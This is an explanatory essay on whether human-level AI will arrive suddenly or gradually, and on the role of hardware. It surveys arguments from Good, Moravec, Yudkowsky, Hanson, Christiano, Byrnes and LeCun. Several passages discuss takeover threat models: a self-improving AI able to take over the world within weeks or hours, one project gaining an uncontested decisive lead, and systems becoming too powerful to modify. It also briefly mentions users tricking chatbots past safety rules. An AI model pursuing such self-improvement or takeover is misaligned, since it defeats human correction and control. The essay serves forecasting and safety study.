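# Will human-level AI arrive as a single event or as an accumulation of capabilities, and what part does hardware play?

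## What human-level AI, sudden arrival and gradual arrival mean

Human-level AI can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people do, about as well as people do them. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some people expect a sudden arrival, in which one insight or one system takes AI from well below human ability to human ability or beyond in a single large step. Others expect a gradual arrival, in which abilities accumulate and each system is only slightly better than the one before, so that nobody can name the date on which AI reached the human level.

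Whether human-level AI arrives suddenly or gradually matters mainly because it affects what people can learn beforehand. When users find a way to trick a chatbot past its safety rules, its developers can fix the fault in the next version. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that this depends on having time between versions. If a system becomes too powerful to modify before anyone has found its faults, its makers may get only one attempt. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay from a group that studies the future of AI, also links a large jump to one party gaining a lead that nobody can contest and to AGI entering the world in a single deployment. Anyone who plans for either outcome is arguably assuming a jump. Gradual progress is risky in a different way, because people may get used to each small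 change and fail to notice where the changes are heading.

### Terms

"Human level" covers a wide range of ability, even in a single game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006. It estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. Chess has fixed rules and a numerical score, so a definition that covers all cognitive tasks leaves much more room for disagreement, including over which tasks count and whether to compare AI with an average person or an expert.

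The leading AI systems of December 2026 write software, do research-level mathematics and work through long tasks with little help. They are still unreliable at some work that a competent professional does routinely. Because they are far above people at some tasks and below them at others, it is hard to say whether AI has reached the human level.

Such systems are models, which are large collections of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples or goals its developers have set. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model is called inference. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training a large model is expensive, but copying it afterwards costs almost nothing. In *When will computer hardware match the human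 brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined big computers at the factory doing the learning, so that each customer's copy of the software would be "born" fully educated.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs in order to predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and E, A and α are constants that come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in C divides the part of the error above the floor E by the same factor, 10^α. A good fit makes the average error predictable. It does not tell anyone which task the next model will be able to do, and a good part of the dispute is about that gap.

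### How the dispute developed

The idea of a sudden arrival goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Moravec started from hardware instead, comparing the human retina with robot vision programs to estimate the retina's work at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Extrapolating from past prices, Moravec expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s, and argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better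 hardware.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in posts that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and methods for millennia without being able to redesign the brain that does the improving. An AI that rewrites its own code would not have this limit. As Haggstrom (2013) summarises the scenario, repeated self-improvement would take perhaps weeks or even hours to produce an AI able to take over the world. Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968, then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson attributed this to useful tools needing "thousands of small insights"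 from a large community, more than any single team can supply.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up the gradual side of the argument and changed its focus. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself. A companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, describes the disagreement as being about whether weaker systems will already have transformed the world before powerful AGI exists, or whether the world will still look much as it did in 2018. Christiano only leaned toward a gradual takeoff, and still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Yudkowsky replied at length in a 2021 exchange.

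### Continuity, speed, date and impact

These writers were sometimes arguing about different things. Good wrote about what a machine could do once it existed, Moravec mostly about when the hardware would be ready, and Christiano about the state of the world shortly before such a machine existed. The word "takeoff" adds to the confusion. It usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. As CeSIA notes, people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, though speed and continuity are separate matters.

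Progress is continuous if it doesn't break from its earlier trend, but it can still be fast if that trend is steep. Suppose that AI's score on some test of ability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply the score by 1,024 and take just under two years, and the tenth takes about seventeen hours. This progress is continuous, because anyone who had spotted the rule after the first few doublings could have predicted the rest, but by the end there would be no time to react. Another *Astral Codex Ten* essay, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski safely.

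A break from trend can also be a small improvement. In a field that improves by 1 percent a year, a single advance worth ten years of progress is a clear break from trend, but it makes things only about 10 percent better.

Tom Davidson, who built a model of takeoff based on compute, separated the date of AGI from the speed of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave roughly a 10 percent chance that this takes under three months, 25 percent under a year, 50 percent under three years and 80 percent under ten years, but warned that the numbers were not robust. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both accept these estimates.

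Even "slow" has no settled meaning. AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the current rate, so Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be Bostrom's moderate one. Christiano's condition is also easier to meet than it looks. AI Impacts searched history for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over a span four times as long, and found only two, both before 3000 BC.

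Christiano's test also measures impact, meaning what changes in the world, which does not always track capability, meaning what a system can do. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum *LessWrong*, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. Total growth stays below 5 percent for the first five years and reaches 30 percent in the tenth. Somebody who watched only the total would see little change in growth for years and then a surge, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

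Bottlenecks can also keep AI capability from showing up in economic growth. Yudkowsky remarked to Christiano that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes up most of the wait (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He therefore expected growth to look ordinary right up to a catastrophe. If he is right, economic statistics would be a poor warning signal even for a very abrupt arrival.

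### Measuring a break from trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump by how many years early the advance came. The researchers choose a trend for the earlier data, usually a straight line or an exponential curve. They work out how many years that trend would have needed to produce the advance, then subtract the years that passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, and five years later it stands at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a burst of progress that only makes up for a century of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

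Chess provides a small real example of a sudden jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association used to rate chess programs in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Its best program had 1,631 points at the end of 1984 and 2,935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of about 57 a year. At the end of 2008 the best program had 3,238. Those 303 extra points equal about 5.3 years of earlier progress, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that passed. This probably explains why AI Impacts has published two figures for what looks like the same jump. Its essay on AGI dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, while its later *Historic trends in chess AI* lists a four-year discontinuity in 2008.

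Some of the jump came from hardware. The association brought in faster computers at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace noted that the average program on the list gained about 120 points then. Without those points, the leader was only about two years ahead of trend. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* goes further and calls the jump an artifact of this one list. But Grace reports that two other rating lists also jumped around that time without any change of hardware, so at least part of the gain looks like better software. The lead over the trend did not last. The top rating barely moved for the next five years, and at the end of 2013 it was 3,241, slightly below the roughly 3,275 that the old trend would have reached by then.

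The measure cannot usefully be applied to the first example of anything, because going from zero to one equals infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts sets such cases aside. The number of human-level AI systems will go from zero to one under any theory, so a useful test has to look at some broader quantity that people were already improving. The measure also reveals little about speed. In the example of the shrinking doublings, the seventeen-hour doubling equals less than three months of progress at the average rate up to then, which is far too little to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts accepts that the same could happen in an intelligence explosion, where each step would be only a little faster than the last, but the result could be much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

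### Four positions

Supporters of the sudden-arrival view believe that a threshold separates merely useful systems from systems that can do nearly anything, and that AI will cross it in one large step. Supporters of the accumulation view believe that systems just short of the threshold will be almost as useful as those past it, so people will build them first and the world will change early. If those systems are instead of little use, the world will change late and all at once. The two camps also disagree about AI that does AI research. Supporters of a sudden arrival expect it to start a period of much faster progress, while supporters of accumulation expect that weaker systems will already have been speeding up research by smaller amounts.

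A third position is that no threshold matters. On this view, abilities arrive unevenly and firms and institutions take years to put them to use, so nothing in particular happens on the day a system matches people in every ability. Someone who holds this view can allow for a sharp jump in capability and still expect the world to change gradually, which neither of the other camps would readily accept.

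According to the fourth position, the answer depends on chips. A hardware overhang exists when there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before the software for them exists. With a large overhang, one software advance could put a great many capable systems to work almost at once. If developers have been using every chip they can get, no chips sit idle, and the new systems have to compete for hardware with slightly older ones already running.

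## The case for a sudden arrival

Most people who expect a sudden arrival accept that AI has improved fairly smoothly so far, but they doubt that smooth improvement in a system always brings smooth improvement in what it can do. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium led, on average, to k new neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows until something stops it if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that the fifty-seventh layer of uranium, which looked just like the fifty-sixth, would raise k above 1. The pile reached k = 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons were delayed. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the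 count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky thinks AI has a threshold of this kind. In his typical scenario, a project at a company, a university or a government builds an AI whose improvements to itself keep leading to further improvements. He was unsure whether going from there to superintelligence would take seconds or years, but he saw no reason for progress to stop near the human level. Human minds are probably far from the best possible design, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they play chess with visual systems that evolved for telling tigers apart.

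Yudkowsky also expected one project to pull ahead of the rest. Poor countries can catch up with rich ones because knowledge crosses borders, but chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors because hominid genes did not spread to them. If AI projects cannot easily use each other's improvements, a lead of seven days could become decisive. He admitted that Hanson's arguments had made him take the possibility of many AIs improving together more seriously.

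Yudkowsky has kept the basic view. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title with "Probably." They add that their case for danger does not depend on speed, since AI that overtakes people slowly would be just as deadly. They think thresholds matter because they leave less time to react. As an illustration, they say that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the trip.

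Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safer, argues for a sudden arrival that does not require self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind today's chatbots and agents, will never reach superintelligence. Byrnes expects a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain, to replace them. He thinks it will go from looking irrelevant to far surpassing people after between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast progress in language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects crossing the gap to take at most two years, and at the low end a single training run could do it, perhaps within a week. He guesses that the new algorithm is 5 to 25 years away.

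This scenario needs very little hardware, which is why Byrnes's essay is subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement". He thinks one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI and even train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at their peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second each, would do a thousandth of that (2 × 10^22 FLOP) in 23 days.

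Byrnes explains how he differs from other people who expect fast progress with a rough formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving AI / difficulty of improving it

*AI 2027* predicts that progress will keep getting harder but that research effort will grow faster, because AI will do the research. Byrnes expects progress to be easy once somebody has the right algorithm, so ordinary effort would be enough. He thinks the important jump will already have happened by the time an AI can do excellent AI research.

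### The argument from apes and humans

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same large-scale parts, though the human brain is three or four times as big. Their lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards. Yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, can do algebra and have travelled to the Moon. If such a small biological change made such a large difference, a modest improvement to an AI near the human level could do the same.

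Yudkowsky attributes the gap mostly to changes in how the brain works, not to its size. He argues that organs can grow quickly when natural selection favours it, so if a bigger ape brain were all it took, people would have evolved much sooner. Better brain algorithms could have let a smaller brain do the same work. That would have saved energy, because the brain uses about 20 percent of the body's supply. But brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that each improvement in the algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

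He also uses a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the number of individuals. With s = 0.03 and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes about 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the spread takes 87,500 generations, or around two million years, which is roughly the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. The mutations that made us human, including the last of them, must therefore have brought noticeable benefits. Yudkowsky concludes that if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

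The best reply is that evolution did not select for science or technology. AI Impacts points out that natural selection rewards short-term survival and social success, and early humans were not obviously much better at those than other hominids. The enormous gap is in abilities that appeared as a by-product. AI developers do aim at useful work, so they would presumably build something like an ape that is mediocre at science before a good scientist.

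This reply refutes the claim that we should expect AI to repeat the human jump, but it does not show that a jump is impossible. A language model's ability to write software or prove theorems is also partly a by-product, since much of its training rewards predicting text. But developers constantly test for those abilities and can shift their effort towards whatever proves useful, which natural selection could not do.

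Another reply is that people owe most of their advantage to culture. A person who grew up among chimpanzees would not invent much, and no one has ever built a rocket alone. Language and writing let knowledge accumulate across generations, and a species can only gain that ability once. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed some such thresholds, but he doubts that we have crossed all the major ones. People cannot copy skills directly to one another, enlarge their brains when they need to or rewrite their own algorithms, and an AI might do all three.

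He may be right that further thresholds exist, but if so, the ape comparison no longer helps much in finding them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. A commenter in the *LessWrong* discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls it an open question whether a similar divide separates us from future AI, which seems about right.

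Model size offers one rough check. The same supplement lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. This 1,200-fold growth in four years equals the proportional increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans, repeated five or six times. The models improved enormously, but no release surpassed the previous one by as much as humans surpass apes. A defender of the sudden-arrival view can answer that the threshold is still ahead, and nobody knows enough about intelligence to rule that out.

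### The argument from one simple algorithm

If general intelligence depends on a few simple ideas, researchers might find the last of them in a single step. If the earlier ideas do not produce general intelligence without it, that step would bring most of the benefit at once.

Byrnes offers the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that such ideas exist. It has about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same six-layer structure, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm used everywhere. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people have used this one design to develop farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.

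That leads Byrnes to a more radical picture than most forecasters have. He thinks neither people nor AI will need to do development work before AI is useful in each new industry. An economist may expect people to do this work, and someone who expects language models to become AGI may expect AI to do it. A person learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours, without a research project or a new kind of brain, and Byrnes expects an AI with the right algorithm to learn in the same way.

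One reply is that people have invented many simple things, and few caused a jump. AI Impacts says it would find the argument convincing if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and if very simple inventions often caused discontinuities. Byrnes agrees that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, but he lists a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat show that a good idea can go unused for years, but they are weak evidence about a field in which companies are already spending billions of dollars on the search. Chain reactions are a better example, though physicists could not have produced them much earlier because they first needed the nuclear physics behind them.

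Byrnes also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He uses the comparison to show that a result can be very valuable and stay out of reach for a long time. Byrnes expects language models to be no more than ordinary research tools in the search for the next kind of AI, while some people expect them to discover it by themselves. He says he would not much mind being wrong, since his concern is what happens after the discovery.

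In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes arguably the stronger objection, that a simple core can still take years to get working.

Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet that core took many years of research to develop. He expects any new algorithm to appear first in a weaker, less efficient version that needs a huge cluster of chips, perhaps in combination with language models. In his view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody with far more hardware would have a system that automates large parts of AI research.

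Byrnes answered part of this in a July 2026 note. To the extent that language models have progressed through many small improvements, he thinks the reason is that they depend on data and compute in a way a brain-like algorithm would not. He may be right, but nobody has seen such an algorithm. Greenblatt's objection shows that a simple algorithm need not lead to a sudden arrival, but it leaves open whether a brain-like one would.

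### The argument from useless precursors

A half-finished word processor is useless. If a mind is similar, researchers could gradually build most of one without producing much that people care about until the last part was in place.

Byrnes expects a sudden arrival because a brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, whereas even a crude language model picks up some human knowledge by imitating human text. Every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also stop a brain-like AI from using language or doing intellectual work that language models cannot already do, so those obstacles would be gone by the time it impressed anyone. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person is hard, but getting it from there to far above any person takes little extra work.

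The figures for Go partly support him. According to Greenblatt, one version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose from about 2,400 Elo points to 4,000 between the fifteenth and fortieth hours of a training run. That took it from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But earlier Go programs, which relied on human games and rules of thumb, were already not much worse than people, so Go programs did not jump from useless to unbeatable.

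Greenblatt also doubts that general AI would improve as fast as Go AI did. He estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, a gain he puts at 5.5 standard deviations of human skill. He expects general AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in compute around the level of top experts. If that rate held throughout, gaining 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times as much compute.

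Natural selection only keeps changes that help at the time, but Yudkowsky explains why this is not enough to refute the argument. Suppose part A is useful alone, part B becomes useful once A is common, and a later version of A depends on B. Each step helps when it happens, but the finished machine fails if either part is missing. Engineers who copy the finished machine could add the parts in an unlucky order and see no result until the last one.

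Language models are better evidence against the argument. They lack abilities that every office worker has, yet more than a billion people use AI. So parts of a mind can be very useful before the rest exists. The argument could still hold only for an AI built on other principles, and there is nothing of that kind to test yet.

### The argument from a missing ability

The remaining argument is that today's models are useful but lack one ability that would make them far more useful. If they already have most of the abilities that human-level work requires, adding the missing one would let them put the rest to full use. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement suggests that the missing ability could be long-term memory or continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does.

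The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for continual learning in June 2025. Patel (2025) compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument, but no notes would be good enough. Patel therefore thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But he expected solving continual learning to bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". Copies of one model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned, and together they might amount to a superintelligence without any better algorithm. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

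Patel gave the main counterargument in the same essay. Because companies have good reason to release new features early, he expected a broken version of continual learning first and "lots of heads up" before a full solution.

By December that reply had become the main point. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected continual learning to develop gradually, as in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and researchers were still improving it five years later. Patel thought a company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected competitors to copy the first success soon, which would keep its inventor from gaining a lasting lead. He also expected diminishing returns,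 because the thousandth AI consultant would learn less that was new than the first. His expected date had hardly moved since June, but he now expected a series of partial solutions instead of a jump with warnings.

Others disagree about how serious the gap is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about its importance, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had some evidence to the contrary. In a reply to Patel's June essay, Greenblatt argued that the gap is a matter of degree. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own performance and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He added that in software engineering, other weaknesses usually held models back more.

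Greenblatt's reply succeeds as long as the improvement comes in degrees. He also calculates what could happen if it does not. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, or more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that suddenly learned as efficiently as a person, with similar compute, could therefore become far better than any person almost at once. He takes this as a reason to think that the first AI to learn as well as people will either need more experience than they do or use much more compute.

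### What would count against Byrnes's version

Smooth progress in language models cannot refute Byrnes, because he expects the jump to come from a different kind of algorithm. He predicts that AI built on it will stay obscure until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, with a few niche uses at most. Until then, the world would look much as it does now, with better chips and more chatbots. People who think no such algorithm exists would expect the same, so a quiet period hardly favours either side.

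His claims about language models are easier to test. He wrote that they would never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He also wrote that they would remain productivity tools, like search engines, and never become autonomous researchers. The second claim already looks doubtful, because the leading systems now do research-level mathematics with little help. If such systems also ran large, open-ended projects by themselves for years, Byrnes would lose his main reason for expecting another kind of AI. He could still be right that a far more efficient algorithm exists, but capable AI would already have changed the world by the time that algorithm arrived.

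The estimate of zero to 30 person-years would also be refuted if a brain-like AI began to do valuable work that language models could not do, and hundreds of researchers then spent several years improving it without reaching superintelligence. Byrnes says that a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove but still lets the AI do impressive things, and that he cannot see what it would be. Finding one would count heavily against his view. A detailed account of the cortex would also be evidence against it if the account showed hundreds of separate mechanisms that each needed their own tuning. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has yet produced a simulation that does anything of practical use.

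## The case for gradual accumulation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Byrnes that language models will not reach human level, but he expects human-level AI to arrive gradually. "It's not going to be an event," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in a 2024 interview, which the *LessWrong* post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes. He thinks science fiction has led people to imagine that somebody will discover the secret of human-level AI and then turn on the machine.

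LeCun expects several abilities to develop separately. AI systems need to learn from video how the world works, remember large amounts of information, reason, and plan at several levels of detail, which he calls hierarchical planning. For example, someone in a New York office who wants to go to Paris first decides to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up. Nobody could plan the whole trip as muscle movements, partly because nobody knows in advance how long the taxi will take. LeCun said no one knew how to train an AI to find the right levels by itself. He expected all of this to take "at least a decade and probably much more", because the abilities also have to work together.

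He also predicted that early systems would have all the characteristics of human intelligence but be only about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and that researchers would improve them from there. This slightly different picture is easier for a gradualist to defend, because if every ability is there from the start, each can improve a little at a time. Adding a missing ability could suddenly make the others much more useful, as Patel argued about continual learning in June 2025.

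LeCun doubts that anyone could keep such an advance to themselves. He says other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months, without detailed information. People move between companies, and just knowing that something is possible persuades others to try it. This is a good reason to expect a short lead, but it doesn't show that progress will be gradual, because every company could make the same sudden jump within three months.

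LeCun's position had changed little by 2026. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and that a team of ten working in secret cannot possibly make them. That puts him closer to Byrnes than his remark about events suggests, since both think that today's AI lacks something basic. They disagree about how much work finding it will take. Byrnes estimates at most 30 person-years, or about three years for a team of ten. In an April lecture, LeCun said that "at the very best" we might be convinced within five years that we are on a good path, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, had recently raised over $1 billion to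 build world models, which predict how an action will change the state of the world.

### Whether language models can reason and plan

LeCun's claim that arrival will be gradual is separate from his claim that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". He gave several arguments for the second claim in 2024. One is that a model does the same amount of calculation for every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces, however hard the question is. Another is that errors add up. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

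P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of error and errors are independent, the chance that a 10,000-token answer is correct is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a very strong assumption.

Language models now appear able to sustain long chains of reasoning, even though they make errors and do a fixed amount of calculation per token. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the models had made an average of one uncorrected error per million lines, independently, the chance of an error-free proof would have been about 1 in 36 million. The models can evidently find and fix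 their mistakes. They can also make up for the fixed calculation per token by writing out more working when a problem is harder.

LeCun partly answers this in *Learning Abstractions*, where he says that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer pure language models, and that this is a very primitive kind of search. Even if we accept his definition, he predicted in 2024 that systems able to reason would have an extremely different design, and the ones that now do research-level mathematics still produce text token by token.

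Planning is harder to judge. A long proof needs a plan, because somebody has to choose the intermediate results and put them in a sensible order. But people still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Mathematics is also unusually favourable because a computer can check whether the model has succeeded, and few plans in ordinary life can be checked this way.

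LeCun's criticism holds up best when applied to the physical world. After the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI which still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence), as Imperatrice reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026). Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun blames the training data. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. The *LessWrong* post cites another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is ten times lower, which would cut the ratio to about five, and much of what the eye takes in is probably redundant.

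LeCun has some newer evidence from a study he published with Randall Balestriero in October 2026. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) reports their claim that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This could matter a great deal for robots, but the mathematical results would still be real.

So LeCun was wrong that language models cannot reason, and at least overstated the claim that they cannot plan. Human-level AI could still arrive gradually, because that depends on how many abilities are needed, how long they take to combine and how quickly knowledge spreads, not on whether language models are a dead end. The gradual view is probably stronger without the dead-end claim. If language models lacked an essential part, somebody would have to invent it, and AI might then improve abruptly. The mistake does weaken LeCun's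 timetable, because he expected progress to depend on methods that did not yet exist.

### Many small pieces

Hanson reached a similar conclusion years earlier. He expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention made others possible. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Industrialization changed the world enormously, but it happened over some decades rather than at a single moment.

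Hanson argued for gradual accumulation in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky because he thought a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning a vast stock of particular knowledge and skills, and that its overall design matters less. He compared minds to cells, ecosystems and economies, which need a great deal of good content as well as a good structure, and he dismissed the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. If he is right, each new piece of content improves performance on only some tasks, so no single piece can produce a jump. Teams can also trade or copy pieces, which makes it hard for one team to get far ahead. In a 2011 blog post, Hanson mocked the alternative by imagining a grand theory of "betterness" that would let its discoverer make everything better at once. He suspected that "intelligence" was likewise a label for many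 abilities with little in common.

Language models are mixed evidence for this view. Their developers more or less fed raw text into a fairly simple design, and the models learned translation, programming and law from the same training process. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had refuted Hanson's expectation that AI would advance one field at a time. Yudkowsky was largely right. But language models needed trillions of words that people had written, so Hanson seems to have been right that a capable mind needs a huge amount of content, though he was wrong about how hard it would be to collect.

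Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a gradual route that does not depend on any particular theory of the mind. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* treats AI as a growing set of services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Developing new services is also a task that AI can increasingly take over. Together, the services could eventually do anything people can do, and more, without any one system being a general intelligence with goals of its own.

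Drexler also describes self-improvement differently from Good, who imagined a machine designing its successor. In Drexler's account, thousands of tools each speed up some part of AI research, and people choose what to do with the results. Progress could become very fast, but the speed would come from the whole research system and would increase as each part of the work was automated.

The main difficulty is that generality turned out to be useful. The leading systems translate, program and do much else, although developers could have sold a separate model for each task, and users increasingly give these systems whole projects. A general model can still improve gradually, so sudden arrival does not follow, but people cannot count on AI remaining a set of narrow tools while its abilities accumulate.

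### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument does not depend on Hanson's theory or Drexler's. He expects a slightly worse version of AGI to come first because it is easier to build, and he argues that this version would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If so, incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

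The profit motive should keep the gaps between successive AI systems small. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much and training an AI that could merely transform the world, since it would have earned enormous profits in those six months. AI would arrive suddenly only if investors missed that opportunity.

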